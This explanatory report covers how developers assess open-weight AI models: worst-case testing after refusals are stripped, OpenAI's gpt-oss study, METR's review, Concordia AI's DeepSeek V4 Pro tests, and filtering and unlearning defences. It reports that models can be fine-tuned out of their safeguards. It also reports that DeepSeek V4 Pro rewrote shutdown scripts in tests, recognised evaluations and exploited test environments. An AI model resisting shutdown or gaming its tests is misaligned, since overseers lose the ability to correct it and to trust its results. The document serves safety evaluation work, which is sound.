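| Fraud | Writing tailored messages and answering victims | Contact details and accounts to receive money |
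| Sexual abuse imagery | Making or altering images, if the model can produce them | Very little |
| Manipulation | Writing persuasive text and posing as many people | Accounts and an audience |

Listing the steps works best for a chemical or biological attack, which takes many steps, some of them hard. It helps least with sexual abuse imagery, because one person with a capable image model can make it alone in one step. A developer whose model produces only text can rule out the images, but should still ask whether the model would help somebody groom or blackmail a child. If the model produces images, the developer needs legal advice before testing whether it will produce abuse imagery, because in many countries making such images of children is a crime whatever the purpose.

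With fraud and manipulation, the main question is usually how much the model lowers the cost of each attempt, since people already do both without AI. Tse and colleagues also point out that a hosted provider can add a watermark or other label to its model's output, but anyone who holds the weights can leave the label out or remove it. This makes it harder for platforms and readers to recognise deepfakes, phishing and disinformation. The loss is probably greater for images and sound than for text, because a text watermark may not survive rewriting.

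### Accidents

Some harms don't require a malicious actor. Suppose a company downloads a model and fine-tunes it on its own customer service records. Tse and colleagues cite research showing that even common, harmless training data can weaken a model's safeguards. The company may then release a chatbot to the public without knowing that it answers requests the original model would have refused. A threat model for this case replaces the criminal with a careless or uninformed user and focuses on the failure to repeat the safety tests after fine-tuning.

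If thousands of applications use the same open-weight model, they may also all inherit its biases and vulnerabilities to attack, and fail in the same way at about the same time. A corrected version helps only the companies that hear of it and install it. The developer should therefore estimate how widely people will build on the model, because a minor flaw in a popular model could do more damage than a serious one in a model few people use.

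### The dispute over loss of control

Developers disagree about whether an assessment of open release should also cover loss of control. DeepSeek includes it in the risk policy it published on 3 December 2026, along with cyberattack, chemical and biological harm, and manipulation. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably steer a model, change it or shut it down. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the category covers models that copy or improve themselves without human direction. For every model it plans to release, DeepSeek says it will run tests in all four areas without service safeguards.

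Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because, they say, there is "no substantial evidence" that open release makes it worse than hosted access does. They promise to add it if such evidence appears. Their framework still has red lines for loss of control, because it takes its red lines from an earlier framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. A developer that followed their framework would therefore have to suspend the release of a model that crossed one of these lines.

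In Concordia AI's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, the model rewrote scripts meant to shut it down in 40 per cent of relevant cases without service safeguards, and in 12 per cent with them. Downloaded copies lack those safeguards, so they might do this more often than the hosted model. However, the model frequently showed signs of recognising shutdown tests as tests, so it may behave differently in ordinary use. Concordia AI also found that the model had limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long. DeepSeek commissioned the study but could not change or veto the findings.

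This is reason enough to test for the risk of loss of control, though it does not show that open release increases that risk. DeepSeek's policy is the more prudent of the two. If Tse and colleagues wait for stronger evidence, it may come too late for models already released.

刘 reports that DeepSeek's policy also distinguishes a model's ability to deceive people from its tendency to do so. A developer should measure both, but a low tendency is less reassuring in an open-weight model than in a hosted one, because anyone who downloads the model can change that tendency by fine-tuning.

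## Testing the model without its safeguards

Once a developer has decided which people and harms to worry about, it has to measure how much the model would help those people. Refusals interfere with this measurement because a model that refuses a question about a dangerous virus scores zero on it, just like a model that lacks the knowledge to answer. On a hosted service, the user gets no answer in either case, as long as the refusal holds. With open weights, somebody can remove the refusals and get whatever answers the model can produce. Developers of such models therefore need worst-case testing, which measures what a model can do after a capable adversary has modified it.

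### What refusals hide

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) criticises earlier assessments of open-weight models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, for reporting only how often the released version refused unsafe requests. The researchers work at OpenAI, which was about to publish the weights of its model gpt-oss. In one test, they asked the model long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to the release. It scored 0 because it refused to answer.

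A version of the model that no longer refused scored 62.5 per cent, according to Paper Notes' summary of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. OpenAI estimates that human experts would score about 20 per cent on the same questions. A developer that tested only the released model would have recorded the lowest possible score, even though the model could score about three times as high as the experts when it didn't refuse.

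Refusal scores also depend heavily on how testers ask. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger model, with its weights unchanged, gave no unsafe answers to a standard set of requests for help with non-violent crime. On a harder set, with longer conversations that resemble real use, about 31 per cent of the same model's answers in this category were unsafe.

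The problem probably grows as models improve. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues compared safeguarded and modified versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with half a billion to 405 billion weights. Modification substantially increased the models' dangerous abilities in biochemistry and hacking, and the gap was wider for larger models because small models have little dangerous knowledge for refusals to block.

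### Three rounds of tests

A developer can find the reason for a low score by testing the model in three rounds. First, it switches off the service safeguards, since a downloaded copy lacks them. The model still refuses requests as it was trained to, so the results show what someone would get from an unmodified download. Next, the developer tests a version modified to refuse almost nothing. If the score rises, the model already had an ability that its refusals were hiding. Finally, the developer trains this version in the dangerous field, as a determined attacker might, and tests it again. Any further rise is an estimate of how much ability an attacker could add.

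A developer that runs only the last round of tests gets a worst-case score but can't tell how much work an attacker would need to reach it. Anyone who downloads an altered copy can use an ability that appears as soon as the refusals are removed, but far fewer people can at first use one that takes months of specialised training to develop.

In every round, the model needs the tools that a real misuser would give it. Hacking tests require at least a computer on which the model can run commands, and biology tests require web search. Web access can also spoil a test, because the model may look up the published answers. Wallace and colleagues blocked websites that carried solutions to their hacking puzzles, along with any page that contained a puzzle's answer, and saw no cheating with the browser.

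### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025 in two sizes. It ran worst-case tests on the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, which has about 117 billion weights but fits on a single high-end processor, to see whether an adversary could push the model to what OpenAI calls "High" capability. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI's safety policy tracks biology and chemistry as one category, along with cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Wallace and colleagues did not test self-improvement because they thought the model was far from the High level there and that more fine-tuning would make little difference.

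They imagined an adversary with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars. This adversary could retrain gpt-oss extensively but could not build a comparable model from scratch. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million processor-hours, which would cost about $4 million at an illustrative two dollars an hour, so the adversary could spend about as much on modifying the model as it would cost to train it.

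OpenAI first made a version that refused almost nothing and confirmed that it still did well on general science questions. It then trained this version separately for biology and for cybersecurity by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and becomes more likely to repeat what succeeded. The biology version practised searching the web and answering biology questions. The cybersecurity version practised on 264 hacking puzzles inside a closed test environment. OpenAI did not release either version, and it described the training only in general terms to avoid giving adversaries instructions.

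### The biology results

The table shows percentage scores on OpenAI's four main biology tests. The comparison model, o3, was a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below the High level. OpenAI tested it with web search and with its refusals reduced. The rivals are three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, which OpenAI tested without web search or extra training.

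| Test | Released gpt-oss | Refusals reduced | Also trained for biology, with web search | o3 | Best open-weight rival | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions on creating biological threats | 0 | 62.5 | 71.5 | 72.0 | 76.8 | about 20 |
| Practical know-how, multiple choice | 68.0 | 67.0 | 75.7 | about the same | 74.6 | 80 |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures (ProtocolQA) | 26.5 | 22.5 | 28.2 | 39.2 | 23.8 | 54 |
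| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures (TroubleshootingBench) | 23.0 | 23.7 | 25.7 | 32.2 | 18.4 | 36.4 |

Refusals affected only the long questions, since the other tests cover ordinary laboratory work that gives the model no reason to refuse. Web search accounted for nearly all of the gain in practical know-how, raising the score from 67.0 to 75.4, while the biology training added only 0.3. The model still had difficulty finding errors in laboratory procedures, even after OpenAI added training data aimed at that skill. According to the model card, gpt-oss did not yet meet OpenAI's indicative thresholds for the High level on such tasks, and a text-only model is less useful for laboratory work that depends on images.

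The fine-tuned model and o3 scored too closely on practical know-how to say which did better. Wallace and colleagues put the fine-tuned model one point ahead, while o3 ranks first in the model card. o3 did better on the other three tests, though by only half a point on the long questions.

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four further tests. On average, the modified gpt-oss models performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web search. But on questions about problems in virology experiments, Paper Notes reports a score of 42.2 per cent for the version with reduced refusals and 36.4 per cent after the web search and biology training. Because the most heavily trained version did not score highest on every test, a developer should report the highest score that any version achieved, or it may understate the risk.

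### The hacking results

For cybersecurity, OpenAI used "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver has to break into a deliberately flawed program and recover hidden text. It held back the professional-level puzzles for the final test. The specially trained model scored 3 percentage points below o3 on them, and its improvement over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error. OpenAI also built five simulated networks in which a model had to carry out an attack from beginning to end, but no model completed any of the attacks unaided.

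Wallace and colleagues give several reasons why the training helped so little. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Web search produced useful information only 4 per cent of the time. The model failed mostly because of poor general working habits, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing its tools or abandoning promising approaches. More practice on hacking puzzles did not fix these habits. Other methods of improving its performance added no more than four points each.

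Attackers can also try again. OpenAI counted a puzzle as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 12 attempts. If attempts were independent, the formula for leaks would apply, with attempts in place of recipients. But repeated attempts tend to fail in the same way, so Wallace and colleagues adjusted the formula. They estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75 per cent of the professional set. An attacker searching public code for flaws on a private machine might be able to make that many attempts, but hundreds of failures against a live system would probably attract attention.

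### From the scores to the release

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached the High level in either field, even after this training. OpenAI then considered whether releasing it would make open-weight models substantially more dangerous in biology. On most of the tests, at least one existing open model matched or nearly matched gpt-oss, so the company judged the marginal risk small and released the model.

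OpenAI trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible and gave it web search, but did not do the same for the rival models. Their worst-case abilities were therefore probably higher than the table shows. If anything, the comparison overstates how much of an advance gpt-oss was, which supports OpenAI's conclusion about marginal risk. However, it does not show how dangerous the rivals could become.

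OpenAI's answer also depended on timing. The company had planned to compare gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, but Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out during testing. According to the model card, comparison with these newer models confirmed that gpt-oss was not a significant advance. Wallace and colleagues warned that their estimates were noisy and that a series of small steps, each acceptable on its own, could lead to highly dangerous open models.

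All these scores are for models from 2025. According to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the leading US models. This implies that its overall ability was close to that of the best US models in August 2025, when OpenAI released gpt-oss. By then OpenAI was already treating its hosted product ChatGPT agent as High in biology. CAISI's figure covers general ability and doesn't show that DeepSeek V4 Pro has reached that level in biology, but a score below o3's gives a developer today little reassurance about a model.

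### METR's review

Before the release, OpenAI asked outside experts to criticise its method. They included METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR published an account of its review in October 2025. It had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the text. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between an early draft of the study and the published version, but says its conclusions did not change.

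METR's review was limited to recommending additional tests or better ways to draw out the model's abilities. The recommendations had to concern catastrophic risks, and OpenAI had to be able to carry them out within 14 business days. METR saw an early draft, a detailed description of the training data and some transcripts, and it met OpenAI's researchers. The results and transcripts in this initial material came from o4-mini, another OpenAI model on which the company had tried out its method. METR did not test gpt-oss or judge whether OpenAI should release it.

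METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI responded with several changes:

- It replaced a faulty version of ProtocolQA, which had overestimated performance, and ran all the models again.
- It added training data that resembled the ProtocolQA questions.
- It showed how scores changed when the model had more computing power or more attempts.
- It described the imagined adversary's skills and resources more clearly.
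- It reported results for a version with reduced refusals, so that readers could distinguish a refusal from a lack of ability.

METR counted eight of its recommendations as implemented, while OpenAI had counted nine. The difference may be a sixth urgent item that METR considered only partly addressed. METR had asked OpenAI for clear criteria for classifying a model as High, and for its reasons for choosing them. The criteria mattered because o3 had already beaten the expert scores on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, so the classification seemed to depend on the fourth, ProtocolQA. OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process". When pressed, it added that it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not disclose them.

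The case for release has a gap, because outsiders can see that gpt-oss scored 28.2 per cent on ProtocolQA but not what score would have stopped the release. If OpenAI set its thresholds beforehand, it could publish them with little risk, since knowing them wouldn't help anyone build a weapon.

METR also pointed out that its task excluded adversaries with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. It gave the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate purposes and then publishes the new weights. Such a company could supply the specialised data and money that a criminal lacks.

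OpenAI received 22 recommendations from all its reviewers and acted on 11. It rejected one to test how attackers might combine models, using an open model for questions that a hosted model refuses. OpenAI said the experiment would show little because hosted models rarely refused the harmless laboratory questions in its tests. That is a fair objection to the experiment, but the risk from combining models remains unmeasured.

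### Concordia AI's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro

Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, published on 26 November 2026, covers more kinds of harm than OpenAI's study but modifies the model less. Concordia AI tested the model for risks in cyberattack, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control, both with and without DeepSeek's service safeguards. It compared the results with those of GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol and the model's predecessor.

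The main concerns about misuse were hacking and biology. The model helped users find and exploit software flaws, and it beat human scores on some biology tests. It could help people fix failed laboratory experiments or interpret DNA and protein sequences. Its chemistry knowledge was extensive but not the best among the models compared. Its attempts at covert manipulation were easier to spot than its predecessor's, and it avoided harmful persuasion more often, though still clearly less often than the other models did.

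In all five areas, Concordia AI rated the model's dangerous abilities below those of both the best closed models and the best open-weight models. But in the model card copied in FriendliAI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, DeepSeek calls the model broadly competitive with the strongest proprietary models. Both statements can be true, because DeepSeek was describing general performance. DeepSeek may also have chosen flattering tests. CAISI found that an earlier version did worse on several tests missing from DeepSeek's report, including a set of hacking puzzles. Another possible explanation is that the model has dangerous abilities that Concordia AI's tests did not bring out.

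Concordia AI could not fine-tune the model for a dangerous field, because it used the model through an API and had no access to its inner workings. It did test how well the model's refusals withstood prompts designed to get around them. When attackers adapted their prompts to the model's replies, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Service safeguards improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology.

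The most widely reported finding was that the model tampered with shutdown scripts in 40 per cent of cases without service safeguards and 12 per cent with them. News reports described attempts to rewrite the scripts, while Concordia AI, which gives the same percentages, writes that the model "rewrote" them. The percentages refer to "relevant cases" in a test built to provoke this behaviour, so they don't predict how often it would happen in ordinary use. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) and other news reports lead with this finding, but Concordia AI's summary gives more weight to misuse and weak protection against jailbreaks.

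DeepSeek's release policy, published a week later, has a similar limitation. The tests without service safeguards that ChinaTechNews describes improve on testing only the hosted service, but the model would still refuse requests as it was trained to. To learn much about what a modified copy could do, DeepSeek would also need to test versions with reduced refusals and specialised training.

### What a failed attempt proves

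If a developer tries to make its model dangerous and fails, it has shown only that one team, with a particular budget and tools, did not succeed by a particular date. To conclude that nobody else will succeed, the developer has to assume that its attempt was about as good as any that others will make. There are three main reasons to doubt this assumption.

The developer may not have tried hard enough. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small and had gaps. For example, the hacking data included no previously unknown flaws in real software. Their tools were simple, and they did not give the model the documents on dangerous subjects that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data. There is also no established standard for how much effort is enough. The 2026 paper *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists 16 unsolved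 technical problems, and its abstract notes that research on safety tools for open-weight models is still limited.

Even a score of zero leaves some doubt about whether a model could succeed. OpenAI ran 30 trials in its simulated networks, and every unaided attempt failed. If these had been independent attempts at one network, each with a 9.5 per cent chance of success, there would still have been a 5 per cent chance that all 30 failed (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05). At that success rate, an attacker who tried 12 times would have about a 70 per cent chance of getting in at least once. The true rate was probably much lower, but the evidence for that is in the transcripts, which show that the model often gave up or ran out of time.

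The tools for running a model will also improve after its release. A hacking model that loses track of its plan or manages its time badly may do better inside a program that records its progress and divides the work among several copies. Wallace and colleagues cite earlier research in which such programs improved results, but they did not try them on gpt-oss. Anyone can use a better program with old weights, and the developer can't withdraw the weights when one appears. Attackers will often have a better open model by then, but that depends on what other developers release, and it is little reassurance to the developer of the strongest open model in a dangerous field.

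A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Concordia AI often saw signs of this in its shutdown tests and in a test of whether the model would act against the people it was working for. Such a model might behave better than it otherwise would, or perform below its true ability. Training it to score as highly as possible should reduce underperformance, because it rewards the model for showing what it can do. This training does much less to prevent misleadingly good behaviour, because a model can learn to solve biology problems without becoming more candid about how it would react to a shutdown.

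Tests can also overstate a model's abilities if it takes shortcuts that testers miss. Concordia AI noticed that the model sometimes searched directly for answers or exploited weaknesses in the test environment instead of solving the problem as intended, although few of these shortcuts gave it the exact answer. Testers therefore have to read the records of what the model did, whether the score is high or low.

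OpenAI's best reply to doubts about whether it tried hard enough is that it used its own training methods, which it calls "field-leading". Few criminals could have matched those methods in 2025, and a group that could might have had other ways of causing harm. The reply is weaker if the attacker is a state or a rival laboratory. A small developer can't make the same argument, because larger companies may know how to improve its published model far more than it can.

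OpenAI also found that several different methods produced little improvement in hacking. This is better evidence of the model's limits than the failure of a single method, especially if scores have stopped rising as effort increases. On the multiple-choice test of practical know-how in biology, OpenAI asked the model each question many times and took the most common answer, which did not raise its score. If scores are still rising when the budget runs out, the developer has not found the worst case and should either continue or assume that somebody else will.

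Such tests take time and money, so developers are reluctant to repeat them. When OpenAI later fine-tuned gpt-oss to make gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models for sorting content according to a written policy, it did not run the worst-case study again. OpenAI's *gpt oss safeguard technical report* explained that the company had added no biological or cybersecurity data and that the earlier results therefore applied. This was reasonable for a small change to a model whose weights were already public, since an attacker could have used the original. It would be a poor argument for a more capable successor, or for a model last tested before much better tools became available.

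## Checking whether safeguards survive modification

Worst-case tests show what a model can do once its safeguards are gone, but not how hard those safeguards are to remove, a property researchers call tamper resistance. If a hobbyist can remove them in an afternoon, the released model is about as dangerous as the worst-case version. If it takes a specialist team several months, the safeguards protect against most of the people in the developer's threat models, at least for a while.

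### What travels with the weights

Service safeguards, such as filters and account bans, are not part of a model's weights. A developer can publish its filters alongside the weights, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes such tools as potentially very valuable. They help users who want a well-behaved model, such as a bank running a chatbot, but they won't stop a fraudster, who will leave them off.

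The built-in safeguards that stay with a model when its weights are copied are mostly trained refusals, which leave the model's knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that describes fine-tuning as adding a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath. A little more training can remove this wrapper. People have already published thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

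Residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards, therefore depends on how long the built-in safeguards last. Suppose a model would cause harm at a steady rate over a year, and a safeguard prevents 90 per cent of that harm while it lasts. If somebody publishes an altered copy without the safeguard after one month and every misuser switches to it, the safeguard prevents only 7.5 per cent of the year's harm. If this happens after nine months, the safeguard prevents 67.5 per cent.

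Developers rarely know which of these cases they are in. Tse and colleagues conclude that estimates of residual risk are more uncertain for open-weight models than for hosted ones, and that developers should report this uncertainty with the estimate. No safeguard is permanent, because someone with enough data and computing power can always retrain the model, so developers can realistically aim only to make retraining slow and expensive.

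### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

If a developer removes documents about a dangerous subject before training, an attacker has to teach the model that subject and can't just remove its tendency to refuse. But because filtering comes before training, the developer may not discover that the filter missed too much until the end of a long, expensive training run.

O'Brien and colleagues, mainly from the non-profit research group EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, tested the idea by training several models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on unfiltered text, and for the others they removed text about areas of biology that have legitimate uses but could also help someone make a weapon, such as the genetic engineering of viruses. They used this specialist but fairly harmless knowledge as a stand-in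 for truly dangerous information.

Their filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for words on a list of biological terms, which took very little computing power. If a document contained at least two of them, a small language model classified it as either about the unwanted subjects or ordinary biology. This second stage used less than 1 per cent of the computing power that training took. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and discarded every document that the word search had flagged. These made up 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main part of the training data, and many were harmless.

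A model can beat chance on the standard multiple-choice test without knowing the subject, because always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46 per cent, against 25 per cent for guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare them. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version. Filtering did no apparent harm to scores on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

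The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training had withstood. (In each step, the training program adjusts the weights after a batch of examples.) Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopaedia articles did not restore the knowledge either, so a company that adapts such a model for its own use is unlikely to restore it by accident.

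The result is less impressive when measured in money. Each attack took about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost roughly $70 at two dollars per processor-hour. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very much, because anyone who can run 100 steps can run thousands more for little extra money. They are more hopeful that the cost of data will deter attackers. The text they used for the attacks came from a project that had spent over $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. That would be a serious obstacle for Zhang's lone microbiologist, who has little money, but much less of one for the biology start-up in METR's example, which could supply such data itself.

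#### When the prompt supplies the answer

Filtering failed when the researchers put the missing information in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and gave the models each question with the summary that contained its answer. The filtered models answered well because they could still understand and use facts they had not learned in training. A model with a search tool could find such passages itself.

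O'Brien and colleagues reply that a model adds little in this case, because a person who can search the web could find the same passage without it. This is only partly convincing, because the person may not understand what they find. But human experts search better than novices because they know what to look for, so a model without biology knowledge may also search badly. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that nobody seems to have tested this directly in large models. Until somebody does, a developer should test a filtered model with web access before relying on the filtering.

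#### Which harms filtering suits

Filtering training data appears to be better at removing knowledge than at preventing bad behaviour. Two other research groups filtered out toxic and other harmful text, and after safety training their models sometimes resisted hostile prompts less well than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, so removing those documents removes the facts, whereas insulting somebody or going along with a bad request takes no special knowledge. If they are right, filtering is promising against biological and chemical weapons but will do little about fraud or manipulation, which mostly require a model to write well.

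The evidence also comes from small models. Those in *Deep Ignorance* were weaker than other open models of their size and had no training as chat assistants. Larger models may learn more from the few relevant documents that the filter misses, and it is unclear whether they need stricter filters. OpenAI also filtered the training data of gpt-oss, apparently to little effect, but developers publish so little about what they remove that outsiders can't tell why. Tse and colleagues still call filtering one of the most durable defences available, which is a fair judgement, partly because the alternatives are fragile.

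### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the overlap with programming

In October 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI used filtering to limit hacking ability in a model about 400 times as large as those in *Deep Ignorance*. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with much more training. The company had noticed that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws during this training. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced the improvement to security-related text in the general training data and to security tasks among the model's practice problems. Moonshot removed both before releasing the weights, but kept the ordinary programming tasks.

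Moonshot also trained a version without the removal, so the effect can be measured. Its test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the core of the Linux operating system. The model received the program's source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to write a working exploit. The table shows the scores that Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

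| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The extra training would have added 57.2 points to K3's score, and removing the security data took away 9.5 of those points, about a sixth. The released model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor. The cut looks larger when measured by failures, which doubled from 9.5 to 19 per cent of the tasks. But an attacker can make more than three attempts per task. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the released model would overtake the unfiltered version's score with five. As with gpt-oss, the true number of attempts needed is probably higher.

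There are two plausible reasons why the removal had so little effect. One is that hacking overlaps with ordinary programming. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out what the program does in memory, run commands and learn from errors, and a good programming assistant has to do the same. OpenAI's gpt-oss failed at hacking puzzles mainly because of poor general working habits, so training that improves those habits should make a model better at both hacking and programming. A developer could not filter out these general skills without losing much of what makes the model useful.

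The other possible reason is that Moonshot started from K3, which had presumably already learned about security from its own training data, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the beginning. A model never trained on text about software flaws might have scored much lower. Moonshot's comparison cannot separate these explanations, so it is weak evidence against filtering hacking material from the start.

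Even if a stricter filter worked, it would make the model less useful to defenders, because finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding it to break in. In AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot argues that open-weight models help more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Biology has a similar conflict, since vaccine researchers also study dangerous viruses. But far fewer users of a general model need advanced virology than need help with code.

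Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid releasing weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", not to make the model harmless. A small reduction in capability may be enough for that. The reduction is not evidence of tamper resistance, because the scores are for the model as released, not after somebody has fine-tuned it on security data. Because the gap to the unfiltered version is small and there is plenty of public material about software flaws, an attacker could probably close it more easily than they could teach virology to a model that knows none.

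Refusals may not add much protection. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute tested K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or attack simulated systems. K3's limited ability was a more important barrier than its safeguards. On average it completed 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, while the best US models completed 28.5. K3.1 Pro scores higher than K3, so if it also refuses as little, someone misusing it would get closer to completing an attack.

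### Training a model to resist tampering

A developer that has already trained its model on unfiltered data can still try to protect it afterwards. In tamper-resistant training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attack on the model and adjusts the weights so that the same attack would achieve less. The developer also trains the model on ordinary tasks so that it stays useful. In a related method, latent adversarial training, the developer disturbs the model's internal activations in ways that provoke unwanted behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite the disturbance.

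Defences look stronger in the published results than they have proved in tests by other teams. Researchers who propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that when other teams attack the same kinds of defence, the best hold for only several hundred training steps, and many fail within dozens. Part of this difference may arise because the first figures count examples and the second count steps, each of which can include many examples. At 16 examples per step, the rate in *Deep Ignorance*, 300 steps cover 4,800 examples. But 50,000 examples would take more than 3,000 steps, so the difference in units alone cannot explain the most optimistic reports.

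A more important reason is that each method trains against a narrow set of attacks, and an attacker can use a different one. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Earlier tests had found both weaknesses in one well-known method, and O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their comparison for that reason and because it was expensive and delicate. A developer under commercial pressure is unlikely to accept a noticeably worse model for a defence that withstands a few hundred more training steps.

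Researchers might do better by training against a wider range of attacks, or by starting during the model's original training instead of after it. Any later training may also be limited in what it can hide. Tse and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which describes this research as promising but so far hard to make robust. For now, a developer should treat tamper-resistant training as a way to delay careless or poorly equipped misusers, and not assume it will stop a competent team.

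### Removing knowledge after training

Unlearning is meant to remove specific knowledge from a trained model. The developer usually prepares two collections of text, one on the subject the model should forget and one on subjects it should remember. The developer then trains the model to process the first differently while leaving its handling of the second unchanged. In circuit breaking, for example, the training pushes the model's internal activity on the forbidden subject away from its usual pattern so that later stages of processing can't use it.

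If unlearning worked, a developer could remove a dangerous ability discovered in final tests without retraining the model from scratch, as filtering would require. When O'Brien and colleagues asked questions directly, circuit breaking suppressed the unwanted biology knowledge about as well as filtering did. The two methods performed differently when the researchers altered the models or supplied the answers.

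| What the researchers did | Filtered model | Model with circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Asked questions directly | Showed little of the knowledge | Showed little of the knowledge |
| Fine-tuned it on unrelated text | Still showed little | Soon recovered the knowledge |
| Fine-tuned it on the missing biology | Resisted for up to 10,000 steps | Gave way far sooner |
| Put the answer in the prompt | Answered well | Resisted answering |
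| Fine-tuned it and put the answer in the prompt | Answered well | Answered well |

The recovery after unrelated fine-tuning is the most telling result, because encyclopaedia articles on other subjects could not have taught the model specialist virology. The knowledge must already have been in the model. Tse and colleagues likewise conclude from other studies that leading unlearning methods obscure dangerous knowledge rather than remove it. In those studies, researchers broke the methods with as few as ten unrelated training examples.

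Circuit breaking still has some use alongside filtering because it covers the case where filtering fails. Models with both protections resisted answering even when the prompt contained the answer, and they withstood some other attacks better than models with only one. No combination of protections held when the model was both fine-tuned and given the answers. Adding circuit breaking therefore helps against people who use the model without modifying it, but an attacker who can retrain the model can get past it.

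O'Brien and colleagues tried to replace dangerous knowledge with false beliefs. They had another model rewrite the biology texts with errors, then added these versions to the training data of their filtered models. This gave no clear improvement over filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the biology test. The researchers suspect that the false texts made the models familiar enough with the style of the subject to guess better. The errors may also have been too inconsistent to teach the models a false belief. Because the method can raise the score it is meant to lower, it is not ready for use in a release.

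### What a sound durability test includes

Developers seldom publish tests of whether their safeguards last. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release. The paper sets out the main gaps in current methods, from which one can draw up a list of what a good test needs:

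- The testers try many kinds of change. Fine-tuning is the best studied, but compressing a model, merging it with another, trimming parts of it or altering its internal activity can also weaken safeguards.
- They include harmless changes, because most people who modify a model have no wish to remove its protections.
- They vary the settings and the training data of each attack, since a safeguard can survive one configuration and fail under a slightly different one.
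- They test the modified model with search and other tools, so that they do not mistake missing knowledge for missing ability.
- They measure the model's other abilities before and after adding the safeguard, to check that the developer hasn't just made the model worse at everything.

People who did not design the safeguard should carry out at least some of these attacks. Its designers may unintentionally test mostly the attacks they prepared for. Outsiders also have a stronger incentive to break the safeguard. They need the full weights to do this testing.

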